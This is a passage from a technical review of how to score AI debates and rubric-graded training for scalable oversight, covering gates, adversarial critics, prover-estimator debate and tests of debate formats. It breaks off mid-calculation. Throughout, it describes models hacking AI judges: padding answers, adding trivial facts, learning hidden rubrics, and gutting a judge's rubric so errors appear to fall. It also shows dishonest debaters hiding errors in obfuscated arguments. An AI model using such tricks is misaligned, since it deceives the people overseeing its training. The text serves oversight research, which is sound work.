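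Giving correctness more weight would also work here, but the polished solution would keep its 64 points, so a proposer that can't solve a problem would still have a reason to practise presentation.

The judge will sometimes be wrong about correctness too. If it accepts the polished solution's wrong conclusion, that solution scores 94, so with the gate its average is 94 times the rate of false acceptance. If the judge also rejects 10% of right conclusions, the untidy solution averages 54 with the gate. The right answer therefore stays ahead while the false acceptance rate is below about 57%. Without the gate, the polished solution always scores higher. But if the judge accepted wrong answers as often as Zhou's eventually did, the polished solution would average more even with the gate.

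A gate also makes a false objection more damaging. If a critic persuades the judge that a right conclusion is wrong, the proposer loses all 60 points instead of the 30 it would lose without a gate. And if every attempt at a hard problem fails the gate, they all score zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

Some benchmarks already use gates. *KWBench* (2026), which tests professional work, gives zero to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion. An answer that meets them all gets 0.40, plus up to 0.60 for meeting further criteria. The reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well the report is written. In *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on banking tasks, a program checks some mandatory criteria, and the judge can't pass an answer that fails one of these checks.

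The best evidence on grading by adding up points comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). When a small Qwen model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on rubric criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

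The researchers had found that the rubric itself rewarded this. When they edited the untrained model's answers, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Length was mostly a symptom of the problem, since cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not improve them.

They then grouped related criteria, so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of them, and added conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled a group's points. After training, the model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, compared with 26.0 when points were added up, and its rubric score reached 35.0. Its score on the doctors' criteria was still much lower than before training. An AI model applied those criteria, so doctors did not judge the answers. For a debate rubric, the result suggests having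 the judge check each requirement separately but award points only when the argument meets all the essential ones.

A separate flag for critical failures can serve as the gate. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade the reasoning in debates between a model that builds an answer and a model that audits it. Each model's confidence in its own words predicted the flag fairly well for the builder (AUC 0.80) but poorly for the auditor (0.63), so a critic's confidence is a weak substitute for checking its objection.

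### Paying only for points that can be checked

A gate is more reliable when a debater can't pass it by persuasion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to questions about images. Where a criterion had a definite value, such as a time or a number, one model extracted the value from the answer and a program compared it with the correct one. The extracting model wasn't shown the correct value, so that it couldn't copy it. A judge handled only the remaining criteria, and an answer that failed an essential criterion scored zero. The method beat reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three training sets, but it also changed several other things, so these checks may not account for the whole gain.

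Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that such checks should always overrule a judge's approval. In one of Wahi's systems, a model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to human ones. The model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The system then filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because most human ratings were near the middle. A simple check for missing ratings would have rejected the change.

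These checks need a list of what to test, but a long answer can fail in more ways than anyone can list. RLAC, short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, leaves the choice of test to a critic. An answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible test, so it is enough to find the test it is most likely to fail. Wu and colleagues train both models as follows:

1. The generator, which plays the proposer's part, writes several answers to a prompt.
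2. For each answer, the critic names one likely failure, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that breaks a program.
3. An external validator tests that failure.
4. If the failure is real, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the generator scores 1 and the critic 0.
5. Training makes the generator more likely to write answers that passed, and the critic more likely to name real failures.

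For biographies, the validator first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic named, which prevents the critic from inventing a claim. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For programs, it runs the critic's test on both the generator's program and a reference program and compares the outputs. A critic gains nothing by sounding convincing, so it can benefit from a false objection only when the validator makes a mistake.

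The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. One alternative checked every fact, and another used a reward model, which predicts quality without checking any facts.

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
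| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC's main advantage here is that it matched the accuracy of checking everything with less than a fifth of the checks. On programming benchmarks, it raised one Qwen model's average score from 50.8 to 53.2 and another's from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on the results of existing tests reached 52.3 and 55.9, and used about 40 times as many test runs.

The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues stopped training the critic in the programming experiment, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted. In the biography experiment with a smaller model, a frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than a learning one (82.5% against 81.7%), but the generator achieved this by saying less. The number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8 with the frozen critic and rose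 to 21.6 with the learning one. Scoring that uses the share of correct claims should therefore also count them.

The validator matters even more. Replacing its verdicts with random ones made the biographies slightly less accurate than they were before training. A validator can also be consistently wrong. If the reference program mishandles an unusual input, the critic can earn points by finding that input, and the generator learns to copy the mistake.

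Many disputes can't be settled by automated checks alone. In a debate about a research plan, a program or a search could establish whether a cited paper exists or whether a sample-size calculation is right, but not whether the question is worth studying. If debaters earn points only for claims that someone can check, they will tend to argue about those and neglect the rest. The designer can limit this by using checks to disqualify false claims rather than to award points for every true one.

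### Publishing or hiding the rubric

Debaters that can read the rubric know what the designer wants and can learn to do it sooner. The critic can also point out where the proposer has met a criterion in name only. Outsiders can look for faults like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, a heavy weight on including things.

A published rubric also helps a debater cheat. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) tests judges with flawed answers that a model has edited to fit a known rubric. The model is told, for example, to add trivial true facts to gain marks for accuracy and linking words to gain marks for clarity, while keeping the original errors. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which turns rubrics into programs, warns that a model could learn to trigger the programs' explicit checks without meeting the aim behind them.

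Keeping the rubric secret gives some protection in a one-off debate, but less in training, because the model can gradually learn from its scores what the rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues never showed their model the rubrics during training. At intervals, they gave it a rubric, collected its answers and measured how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. These answers became more likely as training went on, so the model was learning to write as if it had read the rubric. With a weak grader, this trend stalled or reversed at about the time the reference judges' scores peaked, although the grader's own scores kept rising. The measure could therefore help a developer decide when to stop training.

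A compromise is to publish all the criteria but keep changing which ones count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They graded all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. On science questions, dropout reduced but did not prevent a decline in the score a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model. The score fell 21.5 points from its peak with a fixed rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed.

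Removing criteria at random works less well when they overlap. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, the habit still earns points three-quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they removed similar criteria together.

It usually makes sense to publish the training rubric and keep private a second set of criteria that checks the results, as the doctors' criteria did in the medical experiment. The private set should cover faults that the public one omits. *PReMISE* (2026) lists signs that a writer is exploiting a rubric, including invented citations, elaborate frameworks for simple questions and vagueness that avoids any checkable claim.

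## Scoring debates that are too long for the judge to check

Scoring a debate by vote or rubric requires a judge who can follow the argument. The case for a large software change may have thousands of steps, and a judge with ten minutes can check only a few of them. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters pick out the few that matter, which works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. Experiments with people showed that honest debaters often can't find it. Researchers have since designed a game in which the honest debater doesn't need to.

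### Evasion in debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI used people as stand-ins for AI debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics but confuse most people. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In early debates, which had little structure, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably choose correctly.

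Dishonest debaters often avoided being caught by not answering questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density varied within the ice. Instead of answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added another question. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way, so that claims that were each true led to the wrong answer. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking that explanation, it never gave the judge a better one.

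The team therefore made the rules stricter. Both debaters had to present an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's arguments. The other debater either accepted an objection, which added it to the argument, or challenged it. A challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The winner of the last round, which should concern one narrow claim, won the whole debate. This format, called recursive debate, is meant to make every false claim risky for the debater who makes it, because the opponent can steer the debate towards it.

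The team also changed the judge's question to whether the claim was more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it. They did this because the truth of a loosely worded claim can depend on definitions, and a true claim can still mislead.

### Cross-examination

Narrower rounds led to arguments about what words meant. A debater can't define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and dishonest debaters used this to reinterpret their earlier claims. For example, a debater who says that the bubble makes the ice "lighter" could mean that the cube weighs less or that it is less dense, and can choose whichever meaning the opponent isn't disputing.

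Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent taken just after the opponent made a claim. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't pick the meaning that later turned out to be convenient. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. If they agree, the opponent is committed to one meaning, which the honest debater can attack.

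Barnes and colleagues used two-person teams to approximate the copies. With AI debaters, a developer can run the model again on the transcript up to that point. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, and Barnes and colleagues thought it also helped in practice.

The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and quote only the answer that helps its case most. That could be unfair to an honest AI model, whose answers vary a little from run to run. If the model misstates its meaning 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will contain a misstatement. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this problem.

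### Obfuscated arguments

An argument counted as sound under the rules if nobody could point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making a long argument with one error that neither side could find.

For example, suppose the question is whether 91 is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, without looking for factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. A dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. (Checking up to 9 is enough because any larger factor would have a partner below 10.) The honest debater notices that 7 divides 91 and attacks the claim about 6 to 9.

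Suppose the number is not 91 but a 600-digit product of two huge primes. A quick test still shows that it isn't prime, but no known method on ordinary computers can find its factors in a practical time. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible smaller factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which, so an honest critic who guesses picks the false one a tenth of the time. If the debaters divide the chosen interval into ten again, and then once more, the critic's guesses lead to the interval containing the factor in one debate out of 1,000 on average. In the other 999, the judge checks a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

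The halving game in the 2018 proposal avoided this problem only because it assumed that the critic could count the primes in each half.

The OpenAI team found that people could build arguments like the number theory example for its physics questions too. An honest debater can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest one can say the same about a sound argument. Random checks don't help much either. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 50 of them finds it 5% of the time. An expert may sense that an argument approaches the problem in an odd way, but that is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't solved hundreds of similar problems.

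Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 design by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids obfuscation by having the debaters write out the whole argument. For a software change, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. This protects honest debaters but loses the main advantage of recursive debate, that nobody has to write out or read most of the argument.

### How prover-estimator debate works

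Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the critic an easier job. It doesn't have to find the error, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
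2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits its argument into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover gains in proportion to the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses if it predicted the wrong one.
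5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim.
6. When the claims are small enough, the judge checks the last one. The verdict, 1 or 0, takes the place of the new estimate in the comparison.

In each round, the prover's average payoff is

weight × direction × (new figure − old figure),

where the direction is 1 if the prover called the old figure too low, −1 if it called it too high and 0 if it called it about right. The weight is 1 in the last round, 1/ρ in the round before, 1/ρ² in the one before that, and so on. The number ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to small doubts. The prover also receives an opening reward, which averages 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer, where d is the number of splits. The game is zero-sum.

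Suppose a prover claims that a shop's new checkout code charges the right amount because its discount and tax calculations are both correct. This argument splits the claim once, and ρ is 2 because small doubts about two necessary parts can add up to twice the doubt about the whole. The opening reward is therefore at most 1/4. The split has a weight of 1/2, and the judge's check has a weight of 1.

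Suppose the code is correct but the estimator gives it only a 60% chance of being correct. The prover's opening reward averages 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The prover challenges the 60% as too low and splits the claim into two calculations. The estimator must now divide the 40% chance of an error between them, so it gives each calculation an 80% chance of being correct and rules out errors in both. That leaves a 60% chance that both are correct, the same as before, so the prover gains nothing from the split. The prover then challenges the 80% for the tax calculation as too low. The judge finds the calculation correct, so the prover gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.20, for a total of 0.35.

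The estimator would have lost only 0.25 by agreeing at the start. Changing its mind halfway wouldn't have saved it either:

| What the estimator does when the code is correct | Opening reward | Gain from the split | Gain from the judge's check | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the code and both parts 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives the code 60%, then each part 80% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
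| Gives the code 60%, then each part 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Gives the code 0%, then each part 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weights grow towards the end so that an honest prover recovers the score it lost earlier to false estimates. Eventually the estimator must either give a truthful estimate or have the judge check it.

### Why hiding an error stops paying

In the example of the 600-digit number and the ten intervals, the quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the estimator gives the prover's answer a 0% chance of being correct. The estimator also takes into account that one of the ten claims is false, but it can't identify which, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, and the prover gains nothing by splitting its answer into ten claims.

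If the judge could check an interval at this point, the prover could pick one and say that 90% is too low. It would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it would gain nothing. Splitting the interval into ten again doesn't help, because the estimator can give each smaller interval a 99% chance. In ordinary recursive debate, the same trick wins 999 times in 1,000. Here, the prover would do better to admit that the number isn't prime and collect the opening reward.

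The estimator's ignorance is harmless only if the prover is equally ignorant. Suppose the prover has planted an error in the tax calculation, and the estimator knows that the checkout code has an error but not where. The estimator gives each calculation a 50% chance of being correct. The prover picks the discount calculation, says 50% is too low, and gains 0.5 when the judge confirms that the calculation is correct. It would have gained 0.25 by admitting the error, so it gains twice as much by lying.

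The proof rules this out by letting the estimator use the prover's strategy in its calculations. The estimator can then work out anything the prover can about the tax calculation, with some extra computation. Training one model in both roles might come close to this, but the model can still fail to use information as estimator that it uses as prover, and the estimator may lag behind during training. A designer should therefore be suspicious of a high payoff for the prover, since the prover may have found information that the estimator lacks.

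### Arguments that can survive small doubts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors coincide. This must hold at every split the debate might reach.

Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 200 of 300 studies do. About 50 of those would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors come in clusters, so ρ is 4. In contrast, a single error can break a 300-step proof, and if each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 95% chance of at least one error.

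An honest prover needs a stable argument to win, meaning one that still holds when each step is slightly doubted. If a true claim depends on a hundred steps, the estimator can reject it by casting a little doubt on every step, while being only slightly wrong about whichever step the judge checks. The rules are designed to allow this false rejection because the same estimates defeat a false argument with one hidden error. A prover that has both a delicate argument and a stable one should learn to use the stable one. For a software change, that means supplying enough tests that the case doesn't depend on any single test.

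The game loses its advantage for mathematical proofs. Halving a proof of 1,024 steps ten times gives ρ = 2 and d = 10, so the opening reward is at most 1/2,048, while the last round can be worth up to 1. A reward that small would be hard to detect in training. The number of debates needed for a useful signal grows with ρ^d, which here equals the number of steps, 1,024. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

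Each split also has to have few parts, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false parts. With q parts, the bound on its effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The 300 drug studies could not all go into one split, and grouping them would change how stable the argument is.

### What the proof guarantees

If an honest prover can answer every question in its argument correctly and the argument is stable, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is. In the checkout example, this minimum is the 0.25 in the first row of the table.

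The limit on dishonest provers is an average over many questions. For any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator can hold its average payoff to

P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η (eta) is a small margin. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. From these two results, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can, a prover with nearly the highest possible payoff must answer more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Here ε measures how closely the game meets its assumptions, including how rarely the prover lacks a stable argument. If ε is 1%, the prover is right more than 95% of the time.

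No single debate carries this guarantee, so the game suits training better than it suits a one-off verdict.

The estimator's extra effort is modest only under favourable conditions. The margin has to be much smaller than the honest prover's reward, and the bound on the estimator's effort grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4, three splits and ε = 1%, the factor 1/η² alone is about 655 million. This is an upper limit from one method of proof, and a trained model might need far less effort. Still, it is another reason to prefer short, stable arguments.

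The proof also doesn't show how to find the estimator through training. It establishes that a good estimator of limited size exists by repeatedly correcting estimates wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which training has to do without. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

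### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such an estimator. They trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, as the prover and another as the estimator. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages of several thousand words. Two commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judge, which checked each final claim several times and took a majority vote.

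In each of up to 100 training rounds, they updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover only every fifth round, at most 20 times in total, to imitate a game in which the prover commits first and the estimator adapts.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters went no better, although the 8-billion run took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

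According to the paper's abstract, the agents converged on "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator or give it no information. The results look like a failure to learn and don't support the claim about exploitation, because a prover that has barely changed can't have learned to exploit the estimator.

This is very weak evidence against the theory, which assumes a prover that can split a claim sensibly and answer the parts. A model that can do neither doesn't meet that assumption. The debates were also too shallow to hide an error well, and nobody measured obfuscation. The payoffs differed too, because the judge labelled the smaller claims directly to train the estimator, whereas in the original game it checks only the last one. Guan and Hou say they have not refuted the theory. They also describe the failures as structural and not a matter of scale, but their experiments can't establish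 that, since the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters and ran only briefly.

The experiment shows that well-designed payoffs are not enough to train a model. The prover can learn to expose a bad estimate only if some of its attempts earn more than others because they expose it, and when the claims are incoherent, the rewards are mostly noise. Guan and Hou recommend checking that the judge gives consistent verdicts, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both together. They would add arguments with deliberately hidden errors last. That order seems sensible, because a failure at any stage would have fewer possible causes.

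### A judge far weaker than the debaters

Researchers disagree about whether any method of this kind could work on systems far more capable than people. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, debated Geoffrey Irving at the ILIAD III conference. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organisation working on aligning superintelligence. In *Transcript*, gustaf's (2026) record of the event, Yudkowsky begins by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably cannot align superintelligence. Irving signals strong disagreement, and the two then discuss scalable oversight in depth.

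Prover-estimator debate offers some hope for weak judges because the judge rules only on a single small question at the end, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how much more the debaters know than the judge. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a dispute about a complicated software change comes down to which version of a library the company is running, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

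But the judge has to get those small questions right. Errors at the bottom of an argument can grow by a factor of ρ at each split, so with ρ = 4 and two splits, a judge who is wrong about 1% of the small questions could be led to the wrong conclusion up to 16% of the time. Consistent errors are worse than occasional ones because the estimator does best by predicting what the judge will say. If judges share a false belief about physics, the estimator will learn to predict that belief, and the prover will learn to give answers that fit it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the open problems, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in how they word the smaller claims.

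The evidence for the final question must come from a fresh run of the prover that hasn't seen the debate. This rule, which is similar to cross-examination, limits how the prover can mislead the judge at the end, because it can't tailor the evidence to the preceding argument.

The guarantee also covers only answers that the prover can support with an argument broken into steps. Barnes and colleagues ran into this limit with a question about how a slinky behaves. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation, so the team decided to avoid such questions. An AI model may likewise give many correct answers based on patterns in its training data that it can't explain. Without an argument to split into steps, an honest prover can't count on winning, even when its answer is right and the judge could have understood a good explanation.

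## Testing a format before and during training

Only a full training run shows what debaters will learn under a given set of rules. But such runs are expensive, and cheaper tests can rule out many bad formats first. A designer can work in this order:

1. Choose tasks whose answers the experimenters know and the judge can't see.
2. Measure separately how well the judge and the critic tell right answers from wrong ones.
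3. Sample many answers, keep those the judge scores highest, and check whether they are right more often.
4. Train briefly and compare the results with consultancy and RLVR.
5. Decide what would stop the full run before it starts.
6. Keep auditing for as long as the model is in training or in use.

### Choosing the tasks

The tasks should be hard enough for the proposer to get many of them wrong. On easy tasks, the critic has few real errors to find, and some kinds of hacking may never appear. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge and no opponent. They ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the model learned to hack the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. Their training program compared each answer with seven others to the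 same problem. On an easy problem, most of the others pass too, so a trick that fools the judge gains little. On a hard problem, an answer that uses the trick may be the only one that passes, and there the trick counted for about 2.6 times as much.

A judge may have memorized published problems during training, so new or altered problems are better. If the designer adjusts the prompts and word limits until the results on one set of questions look good, that set no longer gives an unbiased test, so the designer should also hold back some questions while making these adjustments.

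The answer key needs checking too. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 responses by hand and found five disagreements with their automatic checker. In all five, the model had given the correct answer in the wrong format.

### Measuring the judge and the critic

The judge should take three tests: solving the tasks alone, judging a bare answer, and judging an answer with a critique. The second test is close to ordinary RLAIF, so the difference between the second and the third shows what the critique adds. The critic needs only one test, which is to say whether each answer is right. Elasky and colleagues found that debate is unlikely to help if the critic does no better at this than the judge. But a judge that can hardly solve the tasks may still be suitable. Their Gemini judge solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, yet it gained as much from debate as a Qwen judge that solved 65% of its programming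 problems.

A designer can also test the judge on known tricks, but the trick that fools it most often is not always the one a model learns first. Suppose one trick fools the judge 90% of the time but the model uses it in only one answer in 1,000, while another works 60% of the time and appears in one answer in 100. In a training step with 256 answers, the judge wrongly rewards the first about 0.2 times on average and the second about 1.5 times, so training reinforces the second much sooner.

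Lyu and colleagues tested this reasoning by multiplying the two rates for each of 14 known tricks before training began. The model learned to hack the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick it learned was the one with the highest product. Choosing the trick that fooled the judge most often would have correctly predicted the first one in only six of those runs.

Designers can't easily measure tricks that the model rarely uses before training, but the model may still find them during a long run. The original model used any of these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers had to fine-tune it to use them more often. The product also predicts only which trick becomes common first. In several runs, that trick was later replaced by one that the judge accepted more often.

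The designer of a debate should do the same calculation for the critic, multiplying how often the critic makes each kind of false objection by how often the judge believes that kind of objection.

### The agent score difference

Judge accuracy can make a useless format look good. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge that believes whatever answer a model chooses. On their sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without checking anything.

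They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. The experimenters tell a model to argue for the right answer in one run and for a wrong answer in another. Let p(true) be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer in the first run, and p(false) the probability that it gives to the wrong answer in the second. The agent score difference (ASD) is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

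If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from different runs. The judge that believes everything gives 1 to both, so its ASD is zero. A negative ASD means that lying earns a higher score than telling the truth.

The logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero, so for their experiments Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors. It simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), with a maximum of 2. The last column of the table shows half this value, which is the difference between the two probabilities.

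| Format | ASD | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Debate looks excellent compared with consultancy, but it adds only seven to nine percentage points over a judge that hears no arguments. The ASD makes the comparison with no arguments possible, and it also shows that questioning a consultant made the judge easier to mislead. The experiment used only 100 questions and one weak judge, GPT-4o mini, so the exact figures matter less than the method.

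The ASD can miss weaknesses in a format. The dishonest model is only following an instruction to lie, and a model that has practised on the same judge may lie much better. The average can also hide a few questions on which lying scores higher than honesty, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well. The logarithmic version gives the same ASD for probabilities of 0.08 and 0.06 as for 0.8 and 0.6, although in the first case the judge considers right answers very unlikely. A designer should report both probabilities along with the difference.

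### Best-of-N pressure

Gould and colleagues, of the research group Arcadia Alignment, developed a way to stress-test a format without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In a longer format, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single "yes" or "no", and the proposer's score was the judge's probability of answering "yes".

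The team could then calculate what best-of-N selection would choose. If the 50 solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to 50 (highest), the chance that the best of n random draws is the solution with rank r is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The top-scoring solution has a 2% chance with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. If the judge tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones, the chance of selecting a right answer rises with the number of draws. If the chance of selecting a right answer falls while the average score rises, selection is favouring answers that fool the judge.

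On ten programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, selection without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. These gains were larger than those from giving the proposer a similar number of extra thinking tokens.

The pattern differed on other tasks. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selection without a critic already raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On proofs in the Lean language, a critic helped, but a rebuttal raised the proposer's score and lowered its accuracy. Extra thinking worked better than debate on these proofs.

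These results come from 28 questions. With ten programming problems, a single problem that goes from always wrong to always right raises their average by ten points. The team chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, but a second set of 30 randomly chosen questions showed similar trends.

A follow-up comment on the team's post examines why selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference. Averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while favouring the harshest ones helped little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A designer who can generate more critiques might therefore do better to average the scores over several ordinary ones.

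A designer should also read some of the winning speeches, because the transcripts show that a speech can win with a false claim. In one problem, a walker moves at random around a tree, and the program has to calculate how many steps it takes on average to visit every point. The proposer guessed a formula from the sample case. For a tree with three points in a row and the walker starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. One critique also worked out 6, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. Another critique said the true figure was 4, and the judge gave the proposer no chance. The true figure is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The winning critique was right to reject the formula, but the judge did not catch that the critique's own figure was wrong.

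The full procedure with rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question. Without rebuttals, it needs about a twentieth as many calls.

Gould and colleagues consider success on this test necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Selection can find only what the model already writes, and it treats each question separately, so it can't show a trick spreading from one question to the next. But if a format fails under such mild pressure, the designer has good reason to change it before paying for training.

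### A brief training run and its comparisons

The brief run should use the same model and judge in several conditions. Open consultancy, with no critic, shows whether debate adds anything. RLVR shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect feedback. A debate with a critic that doesn't learn shows whether it's worth training the critic. The designer should repeat each condition with different random seeds and put equal effort into the prompts for each. At least one run without a critic should use the same learning rate as the debate runs, since slower learning can also delay hacking.

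*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses another comparison that needs no training. In double consultancy, two experts write their arguments independently and the judge reads both. If debate does no better than this, the judge is benefiting from extra advice and not from the exchange between the debaters.

If the judges are human, the designer should also check whether they are right more often than someone who always accepts the model's answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an early experiment with 192 people and difficult questions on subjects such as law and surgery. The model, GPT-3.5, was right 75% of the time, and neither group of judges did better. People who could question the model were right 69% of the time, and people who also read short arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time.

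The run is long enough when the model without a critic has started to hack the judge. Until then, steady accuracy in the debates doesn't show that the critic has prevented anything. Kenton and colleagues found that training on a fifth of the problems made the same changes happen faster, so a small training set can make failures appear sooner. But it also makes the model overfit, so its accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the full run.

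### Checking the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient

To calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), sort the judge's verdicts into four groups. Let TP be the number of right answers it accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. At the start of training, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so the MCC is

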